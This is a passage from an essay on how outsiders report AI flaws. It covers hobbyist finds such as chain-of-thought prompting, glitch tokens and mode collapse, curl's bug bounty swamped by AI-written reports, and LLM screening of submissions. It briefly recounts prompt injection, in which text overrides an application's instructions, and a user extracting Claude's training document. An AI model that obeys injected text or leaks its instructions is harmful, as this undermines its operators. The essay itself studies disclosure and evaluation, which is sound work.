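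Protection may also depend on a programme's scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that jailbreakers cannot be sure a safe harbour applies to them when companies explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their security channels. A company that doesn't pay for jailbreaks can still promise not to punish people who report them, but it needs to state that promise clearly.

It is also unclear whether safe harbor terms protect amateurs. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. Someone who notices something strange while using a chatbot for work, then spends the evening trying to reproduce it, did not start out with that purpose. A company probably wouldn't sue, but an automated misuse detector might suspend the account before the person had written a report.

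## Discoveries hobbyists made outside any reporting channel

Many people who notice something strange in a model never think of filing a report. They post it on whatever site they already use, where nobody has promised to read it, and it reaches researchers only if a reader passes it on. A few such posts have changed how researchers use, study and protect language models, and the best known came from people playing a game.

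### Arithmetic in a fantasy game

OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the largest language model, in May 2020. Few people could use it directly at first, but that summer it powered the "Dragon" setting of AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which players type whatever they like and a model continues the story.

GPT-3 got most multiplication problems wrong in OpenAI's tests. In July 2020, AI Dungeon players and early users of OpenAI's programming interface found that it could reach the right answer if they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem aloud, one step at a time. This account comes from *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had early access to GPT-3 and published long notes on it.

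The earliest evidence is in Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list that includes screenshots from 4chan, an anonymous message board. In one, players talk to Holo, a wolf spirit from a Japanese novel series. In another, Lilly, a visual novel character, does arithmetic. On 17 July, the Twitter user KaryoKleptid posted two similar experiments, one of which led GPT-3 to check possible answers one after another.

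The trick works because a model like GPT-3 writes one token at a time and does a fixed amount of computation for each. It must do the whole calculation in one pass if it has to start with the answer, but if it writes down intermediate results first, it can use them in the next step.

Gwern gives a simple model of the benefit. If a problem has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *P*, its chance of a correct answer is

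*P*ⁿ

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a five-step problem 59% of the time. With 99% accuracy at each step, that rises to 95%. Splitting a problem into easier pieces improves accuracy at each step, although a small model may still make too many mistakes to benefit much. Gwern speculates that GPT-3 did not split problems up by default because people seldom write out their working in the kind of text it learned to imitate.

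The players' own explanation was less accurate. According to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of an article in The Atlantic, one 4chan user reasoned that a model built on human language needs to be talked to like a person. Later experiments showed the same benefit without any character, so the steps seem to have mattered more than the role-play.

### From the forums to Google

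In 2020, Zachary Robertson posted *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* on LessWrong. Using AI Dungeon, he got GPT-3 to explain how to sum a list of numbers by repeatedly removing the first one, and then to carry out the steps. One copy of the model returned the first number, while another kept the running total. GPT-3 still struggled with large sums. Robertson called the idea unoriginal but said his implementation was the first he knew of.

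Robertson thought any patient person could reproduce his results in an hour. One reader tried, got a muddled answer and asked whether there was a tutorial. He replied that the reader had probably given up too soon, and admitted that he had almost quit several times himself. AI Dungeon was also poorly suited to experiments, because the game could change what players typed before sending it to GPT-3.

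Another reader warned that the most widely shared examples would be those in which a human's contribution was hardest to see. Someone who corrects every wrong step can lead a model to almost any answer and may then credit the model for it.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tried to remove the need for a human guide. They replaced the guided dialogue with a standard sentence that could follow any question and proposed splitting the problem into steps. They credited Robertson and KaryoKleptid by name, and wrote that users of AI Dungeon and OpenAI's interface had mostly shared successful techniques on blogs and social media.

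Their paper came out in February 2021, seven months after the first posts. It gave examples of step-by-step prompts but no scores for them. In one example, GPT-3 was asked to square 3 and then square the result. It wrote out its working and answered 27 instead of 81, a mistake the paper does not mention.

In November 2021 MIRI, a safety research institute whose staff had won several of the early alignment prizes, offered $200,000 for a set of AI Dungeon-style stories annotated with the thoughts behind them. It hoped that a model trained on such stories would show its reasoning.

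Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* in January 2022. They gave models eight solved problems with the working written out, followed by a new problem. They tested five families of models on arithmetic, common sense and simple symbol puzzles. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the largest version of Google's PaLM solved about 18% when the examples showed only answers and 57% when they showed the working.

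They also tested other explanations for the improvement. They had the model write a row of dots before answering, to see whether it just needed more computation. They also had it write its working after the answer, to see whether the working just helped it access useful knowledge. Neither version did much better than ordinary prompting. Examples written by different people all helped, so the effect did not depend on one person's style.

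A handful of screenshots could not have revealed the method's limits. It helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller ones wrote fluent nonsense and often did worse than without it. On the easiest one-step problems, it made little difference or lowered the score. Wei and colleagues also read 50 of one model's solutions with correct answers and found that two were correct by luck.

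### Who was first

Who gets credit depends on what counts as the discovery. Wei and colleagues at Google trace the idea of solving maths problems through written explanations to a 2017 paper by Ling and others, who trained a model to do it. The players appear to have been the first to show publicly that a large model could do it without extra training, given the right prompt. Wei's team measured how much it helped, on which problems and in which models.

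The main text of Google's paper does not mention AI Dungeon, Robertson or KaryoKleptid. It cites Reynolds and McDonell, but only on how much results vary with the choice of examples. Their paper credits the players on its second page.

There is no evidence that Google's team took the idea from the players. Teachers have long asked pupils to show their working, and in 2021 other researchers were already training models on written solutions. Gwern writes that several groups "rediscovered" the technique, which seems more likely than copying. The players still deserve credit for publishing it 18 months earlier.

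The story spread after The Atlantic covered it in April 2026, and several retellings have the dates wrong. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* dates the players' experiments to 2022 and Google's paper to January 2024. AI Prompt Packs' *How 4chan Gamers Discovered AI Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google* dates the experiments to 2022 and the paper to 2023. The experiments must have started before 2022, because Reynolds and McDonell cited them in February 2021.

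Virtual Uncle's *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google’s Research Team Did* has the right dates for the players and for Google, although the gap between them was 18 months, not the two years in its headline. It dates Robertson's post to mid-2021, which is too late, because Reynolds and McDonell had cited the post months earlier. It also reports that Google quietly softened the words "first to demonstrate" in later versions, but does not quote the sentence that contained them. Google's published paper presents the method as a combination of two existing ideas.

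### What a failed test proves

The delay matters for safety because developers test a model before release to find out whether it can do anything dangerous. GPT-3's arithmetic scores were accurate for the prompts OpenAI had used, but they underestimated what the model could do. In his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak calls this an interesting case study in AI risk, since by his count Google's paper came out 19 months after GPT-3's. He suggests that reliable testing before release may not be possible.

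In 2020, some users had already noticed that a bad prompt can hide what a model can do. In his notes on *GPT-3*, Gwern argued that sampling a model's answers can prove that it knows something but not that it doesn't. The blogger Arram Sabeti made the same point in arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020), writing that a failure shows only that the prompt didn't work. One of Gwern's examples was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had scored below chance on it in OpenAI's paper, but better prompts raised the score above 70%. Wei and colleagues similarly concluded that standard prompting gives only a "lower bound" on a model's capabilities.

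Taken literally, this principle would make it impossible to show that a model lacks any ability, since someone could always propose another prompt. In practice, testers have to decide how much effort to spend before they accept a failure as real. The players had an advantage because they were numerous, had hours to spare, and were enjoying themselves. In about two months, they found something that OpenAI's published tests had missed.

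Developers now train models to write out their reasoning, so this gap has mostly closed. Safety researchers also read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the later entries in Gwern's directory include several studies of how well that works. Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) that the method improves results but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to the model's inner workings. The players had found a way to get better answers, but they hadn't shown how a model thinks.

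### Guesses halfway through a model

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist came up with the logit lens by studying a model's internal workings, and posted *interpreting GPT: the logit lens* on LessWrong in August 2020. Nostalgebraist already knew GPT-2 (GPT-3's smaller predecessor) well from running a Tumblr bot built on it.

A model like GPT-2 passes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers. After the last layer, a final step turns the numbers into a probability for every possible next token. In an online post, Nostalgebraist applied that step to the numbers from earlier layers to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. The middle layers often produced sensible guesses, which later layers refined. The post included code, and GPT-2 was free to download, so other people could check the result on their own sentences.

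In 2021 nostalgebraist reported that the method worked poorly on GPT-Neo, a similar open model. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues published the "tuned lens", which learns a small correction for each layer and gives more reliable readings. Researchers still use the original method as a reference point, and *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, cites the forum post alongside conference papers.

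### Words a model could not repeat

On 5 February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published a LessWrong post about a set of strange tokens. They had been sorting GPT's tokens into groups for another project and noticed some, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that didn't seem to fit in any group. When they asked GPT-3 to repeat that token, it answered "distribute". It responded to other strange tokens with evasions or insults.

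The first post had no complete explanation. Readers helped trace several of the tokens to the usernames of people who counted upwards together on Reddit. The names had apparently been common in the text OpenAI used to build GPT's vocabulary but rare in the text it used to train the model, so GPT-3 had tokens it had barely been trained on.

Anyone with access to the model could check the finding by typing one line. Within nine days, ChatGPT had stopped reacting strangely to the tokens. A systematic study followed in 2024, when Land and Bartolo, at the AI company Cohere, published an automatic way to find such under-trained tokens and showed that many other models had them.

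### A name for an old flaw

In September 2022, Riley Goodside, a data scientist who often posted GPT-3 experiments on Twitter, showed that a user's text could override the instructions an application had given the model. Simon Willison wrote about the examples on his blog the next day and called the problem "prompt injection". Preamble had privately reported it to OpenAI that May, before it became widely known.

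The name let developers search for the problem and warn each other about it. Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro, at the software company AE Studio, published a paper on it. Preamble had privately warned of much the same flaw, but Goodside's public warning reached the people who needed to change their products.

The name "prompt injection" was a little misleading. Willison took it from SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent that by marking the text as data, and Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but within days he wrote that he did not know how to solve the problem. The first examples also involved text that the user typed. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed the danger of text planted by a third party, which has since become the main worry.

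### A sound observation with the wrong cause

In November 2022 a LessWrong user called janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*. The post described how text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model further trained to follow instructions, kept giving nearly the same answer where an ordinary GPT-3 model would give varied ones. When asked for a random number, for example, it strongly favoured particular numbers.

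Janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model is rewarded for answers that people are likely to prefer. But OpenAI had trained that model to imitate answers that people rated highly, without using RLHF. Janus added a correction at the top and removed RLHF from the title.

The observation held up better than its explanation. In 2023 Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduces the variety of a model's answers in controlled comparisons, but that could not explain the same effect in a model trained without it. Gwern now keeps an "AI mode collapse" directory of writing on the subject, and researchers were still proposing remedies in 2025.

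The post's title made a false claim, so a reviewer would have had good reason to reject it as a theory, even though trying the prompts would have shown the effect it described. Triage staff could avoid this kind of false negative by recording one verdict on what a person saw and another on their explanation for it.

### A document Claude remembered

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. While Richard Weiss, a LessWrong user, was trying to find out what instructions the model had received, it produced part of a document about its intended character and values. Weiss had seen earlier models invent such passages, so he asked for this one ten times. He got almost identical text, which would be unlikely if the model were making it up each time.

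Weiss recovered a text of roughly 14,000 tokens describing how Anthropic wanted Claude to balance helpfulness, honesty and safety, and posted it on LessWrong. Within a few days Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the text was based on a real document that the company had trained Claude on. She added that such extracts were not always completely accurate, but most were faithful to the original. In January 2026 Anthropic published a longer version as Claude's constitution.

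Repetition alone could not prove that the extract was accurate, because a model can repeat a false statement very consistently, as the mode collapse post had shown. Only Anthropic could compare the extract with the original, so this find depended more than the others on a company's willingness to answer in public.

### An anonymous journalist

In 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that an AI needed only 150 words to identify her. According to the article's headline, she can never talk to an AI anonymously again. This matters for safety because pseudonyms may no longer protect the people who write under them, including whistleblowers.

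Other writers can try the same test in minutes by giving a model something they have never published. Piper has published a great deal under her own name, so models may have seen years of her writing in training. An occasional blogger should be much harder to recognise. Her article gives good reason to test how far the ability extends, but one writer's experience can't show how often a model would identify an ordinary person or confidently name the wrong one.

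### What the finds have in common

| Find | First public post | Who took it up | Delay | What was wrong or missing at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4chan and Twitter, July 2020 | Reynolds and McDonell, then Google | 7 and 18 months | Too much credit to the character, and no measurements |
| Logit lens | LessWrong, August 2020 | Belrose and colleagues | About 2½ years | It worked poorly on some models |
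| Prompt injection | Twitter, September 2022 | Willison, then Perez and Ribeiro | 1 day and 2 months | The name suggested a fix that did not exist |
| Mode collapse | LessWrong, November 2022 | Kirk and colleagues | About 11 months | The stated cause was false |
| Strange tokens | LessWrong, February 2023 | OpenAI's product, then Land and Bartolo | 9 days and 15 months | No complete explanation |
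| Claude's document | LessWrong, November 2025 | Anthropic | A few days | Small errors in the text |

Most of the finders had spent a long time with the models. Weiss recognised the passage as unusual because he knew what a model's inventions normally looked like, and janus noticed that variety was missing after seeing a lot of it in earlier models. The strange tokens are a partial exception, since Rumbelow and Watkins came across them while analysing the model's vocabulary.

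Readers could also check most of the claims quickly and easily. This made *C* in the review inequality so small that a busy researcher might test a claim out of curiosity, without trusting its unknown author. Robertson's post was harder to check, and at least one reader tried and failed.

Someone with an audience then passed the finding on. Gwern did this for the AI Dungeon players and Willison did it for Goodside. Posts on LessWrong needed this help less because many alignment researchers already read the site. The user who complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum had also seen a real problem, but nobody with an audience noticed the complaint until after the launch.

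This last feature is partly a selection effect. A finding that nobody influential passed on would probably be missing from any list like this one, so these cases can't show how much a respected reader improves a post's chances.

### How many posts came to nothing

Nobody has counted the similar posts that led nowhere. In July 2020 people were sharing large numbers of GPT-3 experiments, and some of them must have mistaken a lucky answer for a new ability. Many others had probably seen something real that everyone has since forgotten. Half a dozen successes in about five years are therefore little help in estimating how often such observations lead somewhere, and that rate remains unknown.

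A researcher could estimate how often hobbyists' claims about model behaviour are correct by taking every post from one forum over a fixed period, listing the claims, and testing them on the same model. This would be easier with this month's posts than with the AI Dungeon discussions from 2020, because companies retire old models and 4chan deletes old threads, leaving only those that somebody chose to save.

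The cases are also weaker evidence about amateurs than they seem. Rumbelow and Watkins were in the research training programme now called MATS, mentored by an experienced alignment researcher. Janus was working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Goodside worked with data for a living, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, later hired him as a prompt engineer. Robertson is now a PhD student at Stanford, according to Lara Translate.

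All of them were outsiders to the company whose model they were studying, but most were familiar with the technical work. The 4chan players come closest to the popular image of an amateur discoverer, but they posted anonymously, so their occupations are unknown.

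## Machine-written submissions and machine screening

Readers who doubted the hobbyists' claims could usually try the prompts themselves. When a claim takes longer to check, a reviewer first has to decide whether the submission is worth the time. Careful writing used to help with that decision because it took effort, but an LLM can now produce it in a minute.

A careful appearance is weaker evidence that a report is valid if LLMs can make invalid reports look careful too. Suppose, hypothetically, that 15% of reports are valid, and that 90% of the valid ones look careful but only 20% of the invalid ones do. A careful-looking report then has a 44% chance of being valid. If LLMs make 90% of the invalid reports look careful, that chance falls to 15%, the same as for a report the reviewer hasn't opened.

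Some invalid reports may be more persuasive than honest ones. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* cites a user study in which readers preferred AI-generated explanations for their clarity, even when the explanations were wrong. It also describes an unusually hard-to-catch kind of false report, in which an LLM uses a code change to present an already fixed flaw as a new discovery. If the developers fixed the flaw without announcing it, as they often do, a search of public records will find nothing to contradict the report.

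### curl's bug bounty

The best-measured case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in billions of phones, cars and computers. Seven maintainers handle its security reports, and only the founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on curl full time.

The curl project opened a bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019, which Stenberg describes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts. In the first five and a half years it received 477 reports. The maintainers confirmed 73 (15%) as vulnerabilities and another 92 as ordinary bugs, while 311 were neither. They could usually dismiss a bad report in a few minutes, but long, well-written reports of problems that did not exist took longer. Stenberg warned that "the better crap we get, the worse the problem gets".

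In 2025 the share of curl's vulnerability reports that were confirmed fell below 5%. Each report typically occupied three or four maintainers for half an hour to three hours each. At that rate, the team would spend 30 to 240 hours for every vulnerability it confirmed, compared with 10 to 80 hours when the share was 15%. Some maintainers might have had only three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg blamed "AI slop", meaning fluent machine-written reports of problems that don't exist. But in mid-2025 the obvious cases made up only about 20% of submissions, and removing them all would have raised the share of submissions that were confirmed from 5% to about 6%. Most of the bad reports looked human-written. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of these authors too and that they were better at hiding their use of it. He also complained about people who argued at length that a minor finding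 was critical but would not help fix it.

The bounty's total of confirmed vulnerabilities rose from 73 in late 2024 to 87 at the end of January 2026, or about one a month, the same pace as before. Confirmed vulnerabilities fell as a share of all reports because worthless reports had multiplied.

The curl project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. Stenberg thought the money was a large part of the attraction, though it can't explain everything. HackerOne found that report volume had stayed flat or fallen slightly at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, while curl's rose sharply.

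Some people had suggested charging a small fee for each report. Stenberg thought that international payments and refunds would create more work and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Penalties had not worked. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score after a bad report, but a newcomer has no reputation to protect and can open another account.

### Why the share recovered

The maintainers moved their intake to GitHub, a site for hosting code, and reports became less frequent. In a weekly email, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* said it was too early to tell whether the decline would last and that some slop had already reached the new inbox.

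A month after moving to GitHub, curl's maintainers went back to HackerOne, still without offering rewards. According to *curl security moves again* (2026), GitHub gave them no way to publish rejected reports, label them as slop or discuss them without the reporter seeing. Stenberg wants every report to become public once the team has handled it, including the wrong ones. Outsiders can therefore look for good reports that curl rejected by mistake, which they can't do with most companies' bug bounties.

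By 22 April the team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 (*High-Quality Chaos* (2026)). Nearly all of them showed signs of AI use. When someone asked on social media what the project had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

Other projects' experience supports this explanation. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and Python, reported the same trend. *Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, who also described a shift from low-quality AI submissions to "real reports". Ending the bounty may still have driven away some of curl's worst reporters, and the two changes came too close together to separate their effects. But the loss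 of the reward cannot explain why more good reports arrived afterwards.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 | 15% |
| 2025 | More than double the earlier rate | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

### Too many good reports

The recovery brought the hours spent per confirmed vulnerability back to roughly their old level, but the total work kept growing. In a May 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If each report still takes the team between 1.5 and 12 hours, that is 45 to 360 hours a month.

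In July the curl team accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced the break two weeks in advance. Stenberg acknowledged that attackers would remain active during the month and that the team might not read about an emergency until August.

On 26 October, the project made a longer-lasting change. It now asks people to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them, and keeps only more serious ones private. Over the last few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions as below high severity. The change lets attackers see minor flaws for slightly longer before users have a fix. A reporter might also post a serious flaw in public by mistake, but Stenberg says in *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts that reporters almost never understate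 a problem.

In early November, Anthropic, which runs a service that scans open-source code with AI, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities to curl's new tracker. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed 5. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and 1 was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The project had begun to set a higher bar for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11% confirmation rate is not quite comparable with the spring figures. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing, a much higher rate than curl's bounty ever had.

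By then the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. A rule against AI-written reports would have saved the maintainers a lot of time in 2025, but in 2026 it would have excluded nearly every report, including most of the ones they needed.

### What 120,918 bug reports show

curl is one project, and its reports concern security. Liu and colleagues studied bug reports of all kinds, 120,918 of them, filed with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They picked 100 projects at random from 376 popular and active ones and added the Linux kernel. One LLM labelled every report and the discussion under it, a second LLM labelled them again, and three people settled the disagreements.

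Of the 3,000 reports that showed signs of AI use, 2,508 came from people who had run into a bug and used AI to investigate or describe it. In another 396, the AI had found the bug itself, usually by reading source code. In the remaining 96, a maintainer suspected AI but could not confirm it. The share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

That is far below what Stenberg saw at curl, partly because most ordinary bug reports come from someone using the program. The method also misses AI use that nobody mentioned or suspected, so the comparison group includes some machine-assisted reports. This probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

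The researchers graded bug reports on whether they included what a maintainer needs, such as the affected component and the steps to reproduce the bug. About 51% of AI-involved reports earned the top grade, against 34% of the rest. Among reports to the same project in the same quarter, the gap was about 9 percentage points. But where maintainers had reached a verdict, they confirmed AI-involved reports about as often as others, and the 0.37-point difference could easily be chance.

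When people used AI to reproduce or test a bug, their reports had 2.25 times the odds of being judged valid, enough to raise a 50% chance to 69%. Using AI to diagnose the problem helped less, and using it to write the report made no detectable difference. These are correlations, and people who test their claims may be more careful in other ways.

Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the share confirmed also rose by about 5 percentage points a quarter. But the proportion without a clear verdict grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, so the improvement covers less than half of the recent reports.

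Maintainers paid least attention to bugs found by AI. Fewer than one in five of those reports received a reply within 30 days. Projects closed 160 of them within 90 days. Of these, 96 were closed without a clear verdict, including 71 without any comment. Nobody knows how many were real. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers see little reason to investigate a bug that hasn't affected any user, especially when there is no person to answer questions.

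To test whether more careful reporting would help, the researchers filed 53 reports of bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. They reran every test on the latest version, checked the documentation and named a person to answer questions. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected 2 and had not decided on the other 14. In the wider dataset, they had confirmed only about a quarter of reports. The comparison overstates the benefit of careful reporting, because maintainers confirm fuzzing reports more often than average and the researchers filed no careless ones to compare with.

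### Letting a model reject reports

Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLMs could screen HackerOne reports by asking them to act as expert reviewers and sort the reports into valid and invalid. GPT-5 classified 82% of the 1,989 test reports correctly, but accepting every report would have been correct 86% of the time.

GPT-5 accepted 91% of the valid reports but rejected only 28% of the invalid ones. DeepSeek, another LLM, rejected 44% of the invalid reports but also rejected more valid ones than GPT-5 did. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained on past decisions, did best overall, accepting 96% of the valid reports and rejecting 43% of the invalid ones.

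A screen like this would not save much work. In the earlier example of 200 monthly submissions, 4 of them valuable, GPT-5 would pass about 142 of the 196 worthless ones to full review, compared with about 20 for the human skim. The real figure might be lower, because companies seldom publish their worst submissions, so the models may have been tested mostly on borderline ones. Newer models may also do better.

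The models often accepted reports about systems that the company had excluded from its bounty, since nothing in the text mentioned the exclusion. They also did poorly on reports that relied on screenshots. Giving them a list of common reasons for rejection helped considerably, though Zheng and colleagues tried this on only one type of flaw. Much of what a reviewer knows is about the company's rules, which a model can't infer from the report.

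### How well models judge research proposals

A model that screened theories would need something closer to research judgement, because a theory has no code to run and there is seldom a company policy to compare it with. LessWrong advises people to show their theory to a fresh model, which assumes that models have some of this judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research.

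Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, in groups of three that answered the same question. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, when a researcher felt strongly confident in a judgement, the other pair of researchers agreed with it 68% of the time. The final test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with these judgements 77% of the time.

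The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The others scored within the range that guessing would produce. Luck could also account for much of Fable 5's lead. If 19 models each guessed independently on 92 pairs, there would be about an even chance of at least one scoring 60%. But Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it also improved in a second version of the test.

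In a November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. General progress in AI has evidently not made models agree more with these researchers. But the test is too small to rank the models, because with only 92 pairs, a model's score can be off by about 10 percentage points.

Some of the models' mistakes would matter in triage. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they had seen, although they were instructed not to. An outsider could exploit this by describing a weak idea in the exact words of a published research agenda.

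A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent, by the reader's estimate, about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. The objection is reasonable if the test is used to measure research judgement, but it matters less for triage, since LessWrong's moderators have only a few minutes for each newcomer.

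The bigger limitation is that one capable model wrote all the proposals. None came from a person whose chatbot had convinced them it was conscious, and a model might easily reject such a submission yet fail to choose between two competent ones. The 53% should also worry anyone who relies on a single human reader, because once the obvious failures are gone, which of two theories is accepted may depend heavily on who reads them.

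Models seem to do better on choices that come up within a project. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.7% on a test of research and engineering decisions. A model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so someone guessing separately each time would score 25%. This makes the result much stronger than Fable 5's similar score.

### Making the sender do the work

A model that catches so few bad reports cannot replace the old clue. A detector like LessWrong's shows at best who wrote a text, so reviewers still have to check whether the text is right. Several organisations have begun to ask senders for something that an LLM doesn't make easy to provide.

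STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an optional automated review of their papers for its 2026 edition, then added restrictions for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names, and one author of each paper must explain it in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

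The limit of five papers per person doesn't make each paper harder to write. It also depends on knowing who people are, which curl could not do when banned users opened new accounts. STOC's public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the roughly 800 of earlier editions, though there might have been more without the limit.

Publishing authors' names mostly deters people with a reputation to lose from submitting rubbish, so it would work better on professors than on strangers. It would also shut out people like nostalgebraist and janus, who did useful work under pseudonyms.

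The video tests whether an author understands the paper. It takes time to make, but also to watch. If each lasted 10 minutes, watching all 1,665 would take about 278 hours. An author could also read out a script written by an LLM. Stenberg asks for something shorter, a first paragraph in the reporter's own words that explains the flaw and the harm it could do. He says anyone who cannot write it has "homework to do". LessWrong's moderators want much the same from newcomers, but neither a paragraph nor a video shows that a claim is true.

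SocArXiv, an archive where social scientists post papers before peer review, paused submissions on AI. Banning a subject takes almost no effort and requires no judgement of quality, so it turns away good and bad papers alike. An archive that covers all of social science can do this for a while, but a forum for AI safety can't, because all its submissions are about AI.

The most useful thing a person reporting a software flaw can supply is a reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the flaw on the reviewer's machine. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years and included everything needed to trigger it. The curl team confirmed it within hours. In the first years of curl's bounty, the team took a median of 36 hours to decide that a report described a real security problem.

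Reproducers can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected 8 of 34 AI-generated reproducers (24%), compared with 5% of others. But the maintainers discovered the errors by running the reproducers, which is usually quicker than refuting an argument. curl goes further with proposed code changes, which must pass about 200 automatic checks before a person looks at them. Stenberg says low-quality AI submissions have not been a problem among these code changes, even while they were overwhelming curl's bug bounty.

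Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model could also send a script that repeats the test 20 times and saves the answers. The saved answers would show how often the behaviour occurs, but a person might still have to decide whether it was harmful.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

Mathematics offers the easiest checks. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerns polynomial maps, which use sums and products to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

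By July 2026 a counterexample found with Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, a reader calculates the determinant from the formulas and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place. If it does, the map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that place back to both points. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

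An expert could therefore test such a claim from a stranger without worrying that an LLM wrote it. The puzzles a cryptographer sent Allan Brooks worked the same way.

Most proofs are harder to check than a counterexample, but a sender can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. The reader still has to make sure that the formal statement and its definitions match what the sender claims to have proved. This may take some expertise, but much less time than working through a long argument, and the sender does the work of translating the proof.

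A proof checker such as Lean can only partly screen a theory of alignment. Elliott Thornley won a prize for theorems about when an AI will resist being switched off. A proof checker could confirm that the theorems follow from their conditions, but it couldn't determine whether a real AI would meet those conditions, which a developer needs to know. Many of the theories submitted to LessWrong contain no statement that could be written in Lean.
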